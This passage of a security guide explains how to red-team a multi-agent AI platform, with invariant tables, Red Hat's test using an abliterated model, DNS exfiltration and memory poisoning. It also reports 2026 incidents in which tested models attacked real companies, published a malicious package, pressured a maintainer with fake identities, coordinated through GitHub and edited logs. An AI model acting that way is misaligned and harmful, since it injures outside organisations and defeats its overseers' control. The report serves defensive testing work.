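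Another agent could run code in a sandbox that its developers had built. The code could overwrite the file containing the sandbox's security checks. Casco then used the cloud's metadata service to obtain a token that gave access to a database with all of the company's customer data.

In a third case, an agent fetched files from a private code repository but did not check the address it received. Casco gave it the address of a server Casco controlled, and the agent sent its stored credentials there.

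Seven out of 16 is 44%, but with so few agents the 95% interval runs from about 23% to 67%. Casco also chose the agents itself and used the exercise to publicise its launch, so the figure is weak evidence about agents in general. But half an hour is a short time for an attack, and a longer one might well have broken more of them.

Casco concludes that companies should use an established sandbox instead of building their own, and should give an agent a user's permissions instead of a service's. The second recommendation is probably more important for separating tenants. In the customer-database case, a microVM with the same token would have given the same result. The exposure at Smithery also came from a token with too many permissions.

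The invariant for tenants is that nothing one tenant's agents do can reveal, change or delay another tenant's work. Testers can try to break it with two test tenants. They use the first tenant's login with the second tenant's identifiers in every tool. They also run tasks for each tenant in turn on the same sandbox pool and look for anything left behind. To test for delays, they put a heavy load on the machine from one account and measure the effect on the other. Marchand and colleagues excluded attacks that read data through the physical behaviour of shared hardware, and most red teams will have to do the same. A tenant that needs protection from such attacks should have its own machines.

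### Sub-agents created during a task

Sandboxing is harder on platforms that create agents on demand, because the number of agents and their roles change while a task is running. Public accounts of these platforms tend to emphasise scale. Zhang, for example, cites Moonshot's claim that Kimi K2.6 can coordinate 4,000 steps across its sub-agents, up from 1,500 in the previous version. These accounts seldom explain whether each sub-agent gets its own sandbox or shares its parent's files, credentials and network access.

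DeepSeek reports that an agent on its platform can create a smaller project and pass on some of its resources and permissions, but never more than it has. This limits what a sub-agent may request from the platform, but it doesn't stop one sub-agent from reading another's files when both work in the same sandbox.

Sharing a sandbox is often convenient, and it does little harm when the sub-agents do similar work for the same user. But if one sub-agent reads untrusted web pages and another holds a furniture maker's contracts, a prompt injection in the first can reach the second without passing through the orchestrator or the message bus.

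An operator can require that each new sub-agent start with only the files and access its task needs, and that anything it leaves behind be deleted when it stops. To test this, the red team gives a parent agent a marked file, a test credential and access to a website, none of which its sub-agents need. The parent then creates several sub-agents, and the team checks what each can reach, including its siblings' files. The team should repeat the check with sub-agents that create their own sub-agents, and after a failed task restarts, because different code with different default settings may create those sandboxes.

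## What should a red-team programme test, and in what order?

The tests described so far would take a small team many months, so the operator has to choose among them. It helps to first draw a grid with the platform's components as rows and the five starting positions as columns. Each cell contains a security invariant, a statement that must stay true even when an adversary starts from that position and attacks that component.

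### The coverage table

Supporting services here include the package proxy, the caches, the logs and the programs that process agents' files. Deployment and configuration means the systems that release new code and settings to the platform.

| Component | Author of content | Tenant | One compromised agent | Compromised supplier | Insider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | Outside text cannot cause an action that the policy forbids | A tenant can direct only its own agents | False reports cannot start an unlimited amount of work | A new model or tool cannot widen an agent's permissions | No employee can redirect agents without leaving a record |
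| Message bus | Text from a web page never travels as an assignment | A tenant can read only its own messages | An agent can send only under its own name | Altered bus software cannot forge a signed message | An employee who reads messages leaves a record |
| Credential service | Nothing an agent reads can change what its token permits | A tenant can get tokens only for its own accounts | An agent cannot get a wider token than its task needs | Altered software in the service cannot send out the signing key | No single employee can copy the signing key |
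| Sandbox pool | A hostile file can affect only the sandbox that opens it | Nothing from one tenant's run remains for another tenant | Code cannot read, change or stop anything on the host | A malicious package finds no platform keys in the sandbox | No single employee can weaken a sandbox |
| Supporting services | Programs that open outside files hold no platform credentials | One tenant's cached data never reaches another | No service passes messages between agents or contacts addresses they choose | No sandbox receives a package version on the day of its release | No employee can alter the log |
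| Deployment and configuration | Outside text never becomes a setting without review | A tenant's settings affect only that tenant | No agent can change its own limits | Outside tools in the release process cannot read publishing keys | No single change reaches all ten tenants at once |

A team can mark the cells in the table that its current tests cover. On many platforms, most of the marks will probably be in the first column, because sending hostile text to an agent is the easiest test to set up. The worst incidents of 2026 belong elsewhere in the table. OpenAI's agents started from inside their sandboxes and used a supporting service, and the malicious LiteLLM packages came from a supplier's tool in the release process.

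An invariant is worth testing only if a platform could uphold it. Any platform whose agents read the web will sooner or later violate the invariant "No web page ever fools an agent". The first cell for the orchestrator therefore concerns actions that the policy forbids, which a platform can still block after a page has fooled an agent.

### Ranking the cells

Thirty cells are too many to test in a first campaign. A team can rank them by rating each from 1 to 3 on how far the damage could spread, how easily an adversary could get into position, and how hard the attack would be to notice.

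| Rating | Blast radius | Ease of entry | Difficulty of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One agent | Needs an employee's access | Sets off an alarm that leads somebody to stop it |
| 2 | One tenant | Needs control of an agent or a supplier | Leaves a trace that somebody has to look for |
| 3 | Several tenants | Open to anyone with a web page or an account | Looks like ordinary work |

Multiplying the three ratings gives a priority between 1 and 27. The next table does this for ten cells on the example platform. The ratings are guesses, and a real operator would revise them after every test.

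| Invariant | Starting position | Blast radius | Ease of entry | Difficulty of detection | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens open only a tenant's own accounts | Tenant | 3 | 3 | 3 | 27 |
| Cached data stays with its tenant | Tenant | 3 | 3 | 3 | 27 |
| Outside text cannot cause a forbidden action | Author of content | 2 | 3 | 3 | 18 |
| No service relays messages or requests for agents | One compromised agent | 3 | 2 | 3 | 18 |
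| Programs that open outside files hold no platform credentials | Author of content | 3 | 3 | 2 | 18 |
| Code cannot touch the host | One compromised agent | 3 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| An agent sends only under its own name | One compromised agent | 3 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| Outside tools cannot read publishing keys | Compromised supplier | 3 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| No single employee can copy the signing key | Insider | 3 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
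| No single change reaches all tenants at once | Insider | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Some cells outside this list would score as highly. One is a tenant directing another tenant's agents, which would score at least 18. That test can wait if the orchestrator and the credential service both take the tenant's identity from the same login, because the first test in the table already tests that login.

The last two invariants are on the list despite their low scores because violations, though rare, would affect the whole platform. Anyone who copies the signing key can forge tokens for every tenant, and one bad change could stop all 200 agents, much as a policy entry with blank fields stopped Google Cloud in June 2025. An operator who followed the scores strictly would never test for such failures, so it makes sense to reserve a place or two for them.

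The detection ratings are the least reliable. OpenAI received an alarm about its agents on 27 June 2026 and let the tests continue, so the attack should have been rated 2 on this scale even though the alarm worked.

### Why assumed-breach tests come first

An assumed-breach test gives the testers control of one component and asks how far they can get. Its advantage is easiest to see if the chance of serious harm is split in two:

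P(harm) = P(entry) × P(harm | entry)

The first factor is the chance that an adversary takes over an agent, and the second is the chance that the takeover leads to serious harm.

Even if hostile web pages work 0.4% of the time, the upper limit given earlier for GPT-5.5, a team that plants 200 of them has a 45% chance of never getting in. It would then learn nothing about the credential service, the sandboxes or anything else behind the agent. If the operator hands over an agent, the team can start testing those immediately.

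The second factor is also the one the operator controls, because the damage after entry depends mostly on the platform's own permissions and software. The chance of entry changes whenever a vendor updates the model or somebody invents a better attack.

Milliman's *Securing AI agents* (2026) describes the opposite approach. The consultancy built a travel assistant for Cornwall, with a supervisor that splits each request into tasks and sends them to tools. DeepKeep, a security company, attacked it through its public address, without seeing any code. The testers got the assistant to insert fake bookings, add a column to the hotel database, and call an outside service until it hit its rate limit. The test fairly imitated a hostile customer and found real faults, but the nine findings concern what a visitor could persuade the assistant to do. The operator can't tell from them what an intruder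 could reach with the assistant's own credentials.

The same paper also shows why prompt-based entry tests can miss the flaw that lets an attacker in. It reports that in February 2026 an autonomous agent broke into an internal AI platform at McKinsey in under two hours and obtained 46.5 million chat messages. Even a perfectly trained model would not have prevented the breach, because the agent got in through an ordinary SQL injection flaw behind 22 addresses that required no login.

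Starting a test with an assumed breach is more reasonable on a platform that runs code written by agents, because the model starts inside, as the testers do. OpenAI's agents, for example, did not have to break into their sandboxes. A manager could still reasonably object if the team claimed to have measured how likely an attack is, since the test takes the breach as given.

The best starting point is one compromised agent. A hostile web page, a malicious package and a dishonest tenant all tend to give the adversary control of an agent, so one set of tests covers what happens next in all three cases. Tests of how the adversary gets in can follow, mainly to improve the ratings for ease of entry.

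### Red Hat's test with a model that never refuses

In an experiment Red Hat published in May 2026, Roy Belio tested which controls would stop an attack if the model did everything it was asked. He ran OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on Red Hat's OpenShift software in IBM's cloud.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused every attack prompt. Qwen3-80B cooperated with 83% of the prompts in one group, which Belio considered too few. He settled on a modified version of Qwen3.5, an open-weight model small enough to run on one graphics processor, and the modified version accepted every prompt. The modification, known as abliteration, finds the pattern of internal activity that accompanies refusals and removes it from the model's weights.

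Belio sent 91 hostile prompts at each of three levels of protection. They came from 15 sets of attacks that he wrote for garak, an open-source testing tool.

- Tier 0 had no added controls. The agent's tools ran in the same place as its gateway, next to 22 sensitive environment variables that included API keys and credentials for the Kubernetes control system.
- Tier 1 moved the tools to a separate container that held none of these secrets. It also blocked all network traffic from that container except DNS lookups, which turn names into addresses.
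- Tier 2 added a classifier that checked each prompt for signs of injection before the model read it.

At tier 0, the model disclosed all 22 variables. The table shows how often attacks succeeded.

| Attack | Tier 0 | Tier 1 | Tier 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing credentials | 50–67% | 0% | 0% |
| Gaining control of the Kubernetes cluster | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Hiding instructions in encoded text | 56% | 11% | 0% |
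| Escaping the sandbox | 50% | 38% | 0% |
| Misusing tools | 17–40% | 20–38% | 17–50% |
| Planting text in memory or settings | 25–67% | 17–25% | 33–50% |

With no protection, attacks in the first four categories succeeded 40% to 67% of the time. Moving the tools to a new container, away from the secrets, helped most. The resulting success rate of zero is convincing because the new container had no secrets to steal.

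The zeros at tier 2 are weaker evidence because 91 prompts across 15 sets is only about six per set. An attack that works 39% of the time would still fail all six about one time in twenty. Small samples probably also explain why planting text in memory succeeded more often after Belio added the classifier, since a rise from 17% to 33% could be one extra success in six.

The classifier looks for attempts to override a model's instructions, so it allowed a plain request to read a system file and send it to an outside server. Text planted in memory got past all three tiers, because an agent must write to its memory to do its job. Red Hat calls this an open problem and cites A-MemGuard (2025), in which models that judged each memory separately missed 66% of the poisoned ones.

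Some of the most useful results came from manual checks. Tier 1 allowed DNS lookups to any server, and Belio got a file out by hiding its contents in the lookups. The obvious fix, naming the cluster's own DNS address in the network rule, failed because the network software translates the address before it applies the rule. Belio also found that the tool container ran with full privileges, yet eight attempts to become administrator inside it all failed. This protection was an unintended side effect of the software that logged the agent in, so an upgrade might remove it.

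Those eight failures are hard to reconcile with a 38% success rate for sandbox escape at the same tier, and Red Hat does not explain the difference. Perhaps garak counted the agent's attempted commands as successes even when they had no effect.

Red Hat sells the software that Belio tested. He used one agent and one model, with no orchestrator directing other agents and no second tenant, so the experiment covers only a few cells of the coverage table. The tools ran in an ordinary container instead of the small virtual machine that Red Hat recommends, because IBM's managed machines did not support it. A model that never refuses may also be a mediocre attacker. Red Hat notes that abliteration can weaken a model's reasoning, and Marchand and colleagues found that stronger models escaped from containers far more often. Any control that failed against this model is weak, but the controls that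 held might still fail against a stronger model.

The design is still worth copying. Belio added one group of controls at a time and repeated the same kinds of attack, which shows roughly what each addition achieved. Red Hat also suggests running standard attacks against the platform's normal model first. The difference between those results and the later ones shows how much the platform relies on the model's refusals.

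### A first campaign on the example platform

A team of three or four people could probably run a first campaign in about ten weeks. It would spend the first two weeks mapping the platform as a graph of components and arrows, like the earlier one. The team should build the map from live settings and connection logs, since design diagrams tend to show only intended connections. For example, a diagram of OpenAI's research environment would presumably have shown packages flowing from the proxy to the sandboxes and nothing flowing back.

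The testers and the operator then choose ten invariants, such as the ten ranked above, and write down what would count as breaking each one. For the rule about cached data, one planted string appearing in another tenant's answer might count as a break. Agreeing beforehand avoids a later argument about whether a small leak matters.

Tests of single components take the next three weeks. For each one, the testers first act as an ordinary agent and try to break the invariant. Whether or not they succeed, the operator then gives them control of the component in a test copy of the platform, and they record everything it can reach, which shows how much damage an undiscovered flaw could do. It makes sense to begin with the supporting services, which usually get the least scrutiny, and to leave deployment until last, because a changed setting could disturb the other tests.

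Weeks six and seven are for testing chains, which are attacks that pass through several components. Pillar Security's *Untested Tool Chain and Multi-Agent Workflows* warns that even if every agent passes its own review, an attacker can use a weak agent to gain the permissions of a stronger one. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) describes a company that adds an outside scheduling tool to its customer-support agent. An attacker takes over the tool, and the agent keeps relying on permission checks made at start-up. From there, the attacker reaches the agents that handle billing and refunds.

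Six components allow 30 ordered pairs and 120 ordered triples, so the team can't try every chain. It should follow the arrows on its map and combine the minor faults from the previous weeks. Suppose a sandbox can write to a cache, and new sandboxes start from images in that cache. The cache's owner and the sandbox team might each consider their part a small problem, but together the two faults could let the furniture maker's agent put its own code into a competitor's next sandbox.

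When the testers get stuck partway through an attack chain, the operator should give them the missing step and record that it did so. Otherwise one strong barrier would keep the testers from finding the weaknesses behind it, and a later change to that barrier could expose them all.

In week eight, the testers run one of these chains without warning the staff who watch for attacks, and only a few senior people know about it. The operator should already have fixed any fault that endangers real tenants, so the chain may have to use test accounts or a harmless copy of the fault. The test should start at an awkward time, since the main attack on Hugging Face came on a Saturday.

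This exercise has to test the responders' decisions as well as the alarms. The responders should work out which agents are involved, decide whether to stop them and, if so, stop them. OpenAI is building tools that can halt evaluations by workload, type of agent or task, and the example platform needs something similar. The testers can check whether the responders can stop one tenant's agents without stopping the rest, whether they can stop all 200, and whether queued messages restart any of them.

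The last two weeks are for testing the repairs, and one failed attack isn't enough to show that a repair works. After OpenAI rebuilt its package proxy on 6 July 2026, three early attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed, but an agent got through about 35 hours later. Testers should therefore repeat the attack that worked before and also look for new ways to break the invariant.

### What the published guidance covers

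No public guide sets out a programme like this for shared components, though several are useful for parts of it. The best-known list comes from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security standards. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) presents ten categories of risk, five of which apply directly to shared components: identity abuse, supply-chain flaws, unexpected code execution, insecure messages between agents, and cascading failures.

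The Top 10 is a good check that a team hasn't forgotten a type of attack. But it sorts risks by what goes wrong rather than where, so a team could find examples of most categories without testing a credential service. Milliman says its test of one travel assistant covered most of the list. The launch article for the Top 10 names a real incident for six categories, but none for identity abuse, messages between agents or cascading failures. That probably reflects how few large multi-agent platforms existed in 2025, and the events of 2026 would supply some of the missing examples.

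The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, published its *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide* in 2025 with OWASP's AI Exchange. The guide is closer to what a platform operator needs. Its practical tests cover 12 threat categories, including multi-agent collusion and the hijacking of agents' permissions, and it recommends examining the whole system around a model.

Testing tools lag behind that advice. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (June 2026) assessed a popular open-source program from Microsoft that sends series of hostile prompts to a model and scores the replies. PyRIT did this well, but it can test only one target at a time, cannot see which tools an agent actually calls, and does not cover network intrusion or ways around a login. The report concludes that PyRIT needs "orchestration-aware attack simulation" for systems with several agents.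 It rates PyRIT's support for testing whole systems at 40% but doesn't explain how it arrived at that number.

This limits what a PyRIT result can show. If a prompt tells a model that it is now an administrator and the model agrees, PyRIT can count that as a successful attack, although nobody's permissions have changed. A test of the credential service has to check whether the service issues the token. An operator can use PyRIT for parts of the first two columns of the coverage table but will have to write most of the other tests itself.

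Among government guidance from 2026, the document from the Australian Signals Directorate is the most useful on shared components. Six agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain co-wrote it. It warns about keys that several agents share, replayed messages and hidden channels, and describes an orchestrator that keeps replanning until the system runs short of resources. It says that analysing components one at a time is insufficient, and recommends System-Theoretic Process Analysis, which starts from the losses an organisation cannot accept and works back to the controls whose failure could cause them. That is a good way to choose invariants. But the document's advice on red-teaming is only four bullet points long. One suggests "multi-agent red teaming or chaos testing" (causing failures on purpose) without saying where to start or what to measure.

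NIST, the American standards agency, is adapting its general catalogue of security controls to AI systems, and in August 2026 its proposed use cases included multi-agent systems. A finished version would list the controls operators should have, and a red team could then try to defeat each one. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, covers agents that work across organisations. The furniture maker would find it relevant to a timber supplier's quotation agent, but less relevant to a message bus that one operator runs for everyone.

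### People or agents as testers

A ten-week campaign tests the platform only as it is during those ten weeks. After the July incident, OpenAI recommended that organisations have their own AI agents continuously attack their key invariants, because production systems change quickly and several unrelated changes over days or weeks can combine to open a gap. If a gap appears at a random time and a team tests for it every six months, it stays open for three months on average before the next test. With a daily test, the average is 12 hours.

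OpenAI's timeline supports this. One of its agents had written a file to the package proxy by 20 April, nearly twelve weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. A daily test in which one sandbox left a marker and another looked for it could have revealed the problem by then. But somebody would have had to think of that test, and OpenAI had assumed that agents in separate containers could not communicate.

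People are still better placed to question such assumptions, and an exercise that tests responders' judgement needs people on both sides. Belio's manual checks found the leak through DNS when the credential tests at the same tier showed no successes. Microsoft's team similarly wants a skilled professional to guide PyRIT and investigate what it finds, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. The balance between people and automation may shift as models improve. OpenAI is starting with its existing security and red teams and moving towards more autonomous testing.

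Using agents as testers also creates problems. A model may decline to attack without reporting it, so each run should include a planted weakness that the agent ought to find. An agent that runs the same model as the platform's own agents may overlook the same things they do. Daily attacks will also set off alarms, and staff who get used to these may ignore a real attack.

Broad access is the most serious risk. Suppose the operator of the example platform gives one testing agent credentials for all ten tenants so that it can check everything. In the earlier calculation, with separate credentials and a 0.5% chance of compromise for each agent, the expected loss was one agent. A testing agent with the same 0.5% chance and access to all 200 agents would add 200 × 0.5% = 1 agent, doubling the expected loss. It would also make it possible again to lose all 200 at once.

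The testing agent could also exceed its instructions on its own. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a security test. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advises organisations to give AI agents only the permissions they need for approved tasks and to require human approval for high-impact actions.

An assumed-breach test that starts from one compromised agent needs only an ordinary agent's permissions. It can run every day to check whether a sandbox can reach the internet, read a test marker belonging to another tenant or obtain a token with broader permissions. Tests that start with control of the orchestrator or the credential service need far more access, so people should run them under supervision in a separate copy of the platform.

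The example platform could reasonably run daily tests by agents with ordinary permissions, plus a human-led campaign once or twice a year and after any major redesign. Whenever the human testers find a new way to break an invariant, they can add it to the daily tests.

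## How can the tests be run without harming real systems?

Several tests of AI models' hacking skills in 2026 ended in attacks on real organisations. OpenAI's agents had to break out of their test environment to reach Hugging Face, but in the other cases the environment was already connected to the internet. A red team on the example platform would also tell agents to attack targets, so it has to plan for the possibility that the test environment doesn't match its description.

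### Test ranges left online by mistake

A cyber range is a simulated network for practising attacks. In a capture-the-flag exercise, a model has to break into a machine on the range and find a hidden piece of text. The company Irregular runs such exercises for several AI developers and ran the range in all the incidents below.

| Developer | What it believed about the network | What was true | Who was harmed | How the incident came to light |
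|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No internet access | Open connection | Three organisations | Anthropic reviewed 141,006 old runs after OpenAI's disclosure in July |
| Meta | No internet access | Open connection | One unnamed company | Irregular says it told the developers in late July, and the press reported it in August |
| Google | No internet access | Open connection | Three companies | Irregular says it told the developers in late July, and the press reported it in September |

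The most detailed account is Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular left the connection open, and neither company knew. Anthropic's prompt told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. Six runs led to break-ins:

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its simulated target, a made-up company whose name matched a real domain. It attacked the real company instead, took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason.
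- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One was a security company's malware scanner, and Mythos 5 used credentials from it to get further into that company. Early in the run, it had reasoned that publishing the package would be wrong on the real internet, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

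Anthropic began its review on 23 July, stopped all its cyber evaluations that day, and notified Irregular and the three organisations on 27 July. The earliest incidents dated from April, and the two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) mentions that Anthropic later reported a fourth incident.

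Meta has published much less. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), it blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular and said its Muse Spark model had exploited a vulnerability at another company. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* cites an unnamed source who said the model also changed that company's internal systems.

Google's incidents took place in May. According to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*, Gemini guessed a password at a real company with the same name as its fictional target. It got into two other companies with credentials it found in public repositories. Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, reports that it took no information.

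Google told the three companies but not the public, because it thought its safety measures had worked. Its vice-president of security engineering, quoted in Financial Express' *How Google Gemini hacked 3 companies during AI safety tests*, said the model stopped in all three cases. It seems generous to say the measures worked, since Gemini had already entered all three companies' systems. Opus 4.7's behaviour also shows that a red team can't rely on a model to stop.

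An OpenAI model attacked a real website through the same fault, according to a company post quoted by Willison (2026), so one supplier's mistake affected four developers. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the problem to a single scenario, while Anthropic's account describes three. The Record quotes a critic who says outside readers cannot check anything in Irregular's post.

Irregular had checked that its fictional company name was unused, but missed a little-known domain. It also had trouble noticing the attacks afterwards, because they usually came hundreds of steps into a run and ordinary security monitors flag most of what a model does in a hacking test.

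Reading transcripts would probably not have helped much either. With only six such runs in 141,006, someone who read 1,000 transcripts at random would have had about a 4% chance of finding any of them. Trying to connect to the internet once before each run would have been a much easier way to find the fault.

### Internet access left on deliberately

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs with seven models on two ranges. AISI deliberately let its agents reach the internet so that they could download tools, and it switched off the developers' filters against hacking to measure the models' full ability. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

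Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, across nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. These rates are far higher than Anthropic's rate of six in 141,006 runs, but the tasks and conditions were too different for a fair comparison.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project and created fake identities to press the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. Another agent left messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind, which made GitHub an undeclared message bus, much like OpenAI's package proxy.

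AISI found no resulting harm, but says only human vigilance prevented it in several cases. The activity began on 25 July. On 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, and staff ended every run within an hour of the alert.

The agents never tried to escape from their virtual machines, which were there to protect AISI's other systems, but nothing comparable protected everyone else on the internet. AISI had once judged that risk acceptable and did not revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved. It also found that some prompts contained errors that led agents to believe the task had no permitted solution. These errors don't fully explain the behaviour, because some agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

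### Testing tools that the target can attack

A system under test can also attack the tester. *Red Teaming the AI Red-team* (Pasquini and Bazyli) first showed this for ten popular agents that run penetration tests automatically. The full study, *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* (Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues, 2026), covers twelve agents.

The attacker in the study controls only the target and uses no prompt injection. They leave a program there that the agent seems to need for its test. The agent downloads the program, inspects it, finds nothing wrong and runs it, which gives the attacker control of the environment where the agent's commands run.

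To measure how often the attack works, the researchers rebuilt ten of the tools in a common framework and tried three such programs against six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The attack succeeded in 176 of 180 runs, or 97.8%. In the other four, the model refused to start the penetration test.

What the attacker could do next depended on the tool's design. They could steal secrets from 11 of the 12 tools and reach the operator's own machine through 10. The tools shared several faults:

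- The worker, which runs commands, was often poorly separated from the orchestrator, which holds the keys. In some tools they shared a container, and in others a writable folder or a network.
- Many workers had extra privileges because port scanners and similar programs need low-level network access. Three tools had no sandbox at all.
- Seven tools had rules against attacking forbidden targets, but they checked only the commands the model proposed. An attacker who controlled the worker could ignore them.

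The researchers work for Cracken, which sells a competing product, and they designed all three hostile programs. The success rate might be lower against hostile programs written by someone else. But the design faults matter more here, and anyone can check them because the tools are open source.

On the example platform, a real intruder who already controlled one agent could leave a program of this kind for the daily testing agent and take over the testing agent's credentials. The intruder might also make a broken boundary look secure, since *Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents* (2026) lists corrupted assessment results among the effects of such attacks.

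Pasquini and colleagues recommend designing the tool as if the worker were already hostile. The worker should hold no secrets, and its network limits should be enforced from outside. Programs that need extra privileges should run in separate containers that accept only a few kinds of request. In earlier slides, they also recommend that the operator reset the worker before every test.

### Rules of engagement

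Rules of engagement are a written agreement about what testers may attack, how they may attack it, and when they must stop. Each of the eight safeguards below would have helped in at least one of the 2026 incidents.

| Safeguard | Event behind it |
|---|---|
| A replica with invented data and marked dummy credentials | Gemini used real companies' credentials, and Opus 4.7 reached production data |
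| A check of network isolation from inside, before every run | Anthropic and Irregular both thought an open connection was closed |
| A written scope, enforced by technical limits | Anthropic's prompt set no limits on where to look for the flag |
| Separate accounts and logs for testers | An agent in AISI's test edited its earlier activity to look harmless |
| Limits on time and spending | Mythos 5 tried to get money for a phone number so that it could open an email account |
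| A stop mechanism tested beforehand | OpenAI began stopping its tests on 19 July more than five hours after the alert |
| Named people with authority to stop | OpenAI's on-call staff let a run continue after the alarm on 27 June |
| A plan for notifying third parties | Anthropic had still not reached one of the three organisations when it published |

The replica is a separate copy of the platform with invented tenants and contracts. Its credentials carry a recognisable mark and give no access to anything outside it. Testers may use only marked credentials, and if they find an unmarked one, the run stops until someone has traced its source. Invented companies should have web addresses ending in ".test", which internet standards reserve so that nobody can register them. Irregular plans to recheck its fictional names before each run, which a reserved ending makes unnecessary. The ending might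 reveal to a model that it is in a test, but this matters less when testing a platform than when measuring a model's behaviour.

The network check can reuse the earlier test with the team's own server outside the allowlist. A small program in a sandbox with the same settings as the agents' tries to reach that server directly, through DNS, and through each allowed service. The run starts only if every attempt fails. The team must also confirm from elsewhere that the server is working, because connections to a broken server would fail even if the sandbox allowed them.

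This check would have found Irregular's open connection, but probably not the route through OpenAI's package proxy, which agents opened during their runs by attacking the proxy. A firewall outside the replica should therefore log every outgoing connection and end the run if a connection reaches an address that isn't on the list.

Irregular argues that a realistic test sometimes needs controlled internet access, but according to Semafor, it has cut off all access until it has a new process for containing models. The example platform's team can test without internet access by putting its hostile web pages and a fixed set of software packages inside the replica. If an outside company hosts the agents' model, the replica still needs a connection to that company, and the team should turn off any web search that the company runs on its own machines.

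The agents' prompt should truthfully describe the written scope, which lists the components, accounts and hours of the test. Irregular's instructions gave the target's internal addresses, but some models went outside them when they ran into difficulty. Anthropic thinks clearly stating which systems were in scope would probably have prevented its incidents. Its prompt instead included the claim that there was no internet access, which gave the models a reason to treat real companies as simulated. It would be safer to tell agents that anything outside the listed addresses is real and forbidden. Someone should also confirm that each task can be solved by permitted means.

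Each tester, human or agent, needs a separate account so that responders can tell the test from a real attack and shut off one tester at a time. The logs should go to a store where testers can add entries but not change them. The store also needs strong protection because the logs will contain the weaknesses and credentials that the testers find. Pasquini and colleagues could steal logs of earlier tests, among other things.

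A token limit controls the cost of a run, but it wouldn't necessarily have stopped Mythos 5 from looking for money elsewhere, so test agents should have no means of payment. A short time limit could miss attacks, which usually came late in a run on Irregular's range, but Marchand and colleagues found that models also escape from more sandboxes when they have longer. Runs on the live platform should therefore be short, with longer ones kept to the replica.

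To rehearse a stop, the team starts harmless agents in every part of the replica, orders them to stop, and measures the time until the last process ends and the last test credential stops working. The order should travel by a route that the test can't overload or control. Stopping the agents doesn't remove the accounts, files and packages they have already created, so the team also needs a list of these. In Anthropic's case, PyPI's own security systems removed the package.

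At least one tester and one member of the operator's staff should be on duty during every run. Either should be able to stop the run without asking anyone, but both should have to agree to restart it. The rules should also specify who can approve weaker safeguards for a test, a point the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) raised in a letter to Meta.

The plan for third parties lists contacts at each tenant, the cloud provider, the model's supplier and the main package registries. If the agents enter an outside system without authorisation, the testers should notify those affected within a day, even if the agents took nothing. The testers can't rely on complaints, because victims may not notice the entry. AISI worked with GitHub to remove what its agent had left there.

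### Replica or production?

A replica lets testers crash machines and take over the credential service without affecting customers. Its main weakness is that a replica built from the system's design won't include configuration drift, the differences that build up between the design and the live settings. For example, somebody might open a network port during an emergency and forget to close it, or give an agent extra permissions for one urgent job.

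A red team exercise by CISA (2024) on a live American federal network shows how much such mistakes can matter. The testers took over one part of the network through an unpatched web server but lacked the credentials to go further. They got into the Windows part separately through phishing and found unsecured administrator credentials there, which gave them control of the whole Windows domain. A replica built from the agency's official design would presumably have had a patched server and no unsecured credentials.

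Tests on the live platform put real customers at risk, and frequent tests add to that risk. If a test has a 1 in 10,000 chance of disrupting a real tenant, running it every day gives about a 3.6% chance of a disruption each year. The example platform could limit the danger by testing in four stages:

1. The team runs every attack in the replica, including those that start with control of the orchestrator or the credential service.
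2. It compares the replica's permissions, network rules and software versions with the live ones, without attacking anything. The operator then corrects each difference or copies it into the replica. This finds much of the drift cheaply, but not a key in a file that everyone has forgotten.
3. It creates two dummy tenants on the live platform and tests whether one can reach the other. The testers have only an ordinary agent's permissions and look for harmless markers. If they see a real tenant's data, they stop and tell that tenant.
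4. It runs the unannounced exercise from week eight of the campaign.

The team moves to the next stage only after the operator has repaired the serious faults found in the previous one. At stage three, all the dummy tenants' sandboxes should run on one machine, so that a crash affects at most the other agents there. The dummy tenants should also have copies of real tenants' settings. Otherwise the test might pass while the furniture maker's account still has an old exception that lets a competitor in.

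The replica can show whether the design is sound, but some invariants depend on live settings, outside services or the staff on duty.

| Invariant | Where to test it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Code cannot touch the host | Replica | A failed escape can crash a machine that tenants share |
| False reports cannot start an unlimited amount of work | Replica | The extra work could slow every tenant |
| Nobody can copy the signing key | Replica | Copying the real key would endanger every tenant |
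| No live credential permits more than its task needs | Production only | The replica has only dummy credentials |
| A revoked token stops working everywhere within a minute | Production only | Outside services keep their own caches |
| Live sandboxes can reach only listed addresses | Production only | The live network rules may have drifted |
| A serious alarm leads somebody to stop the agents | Production only | The result depends on the real staff and their workload |

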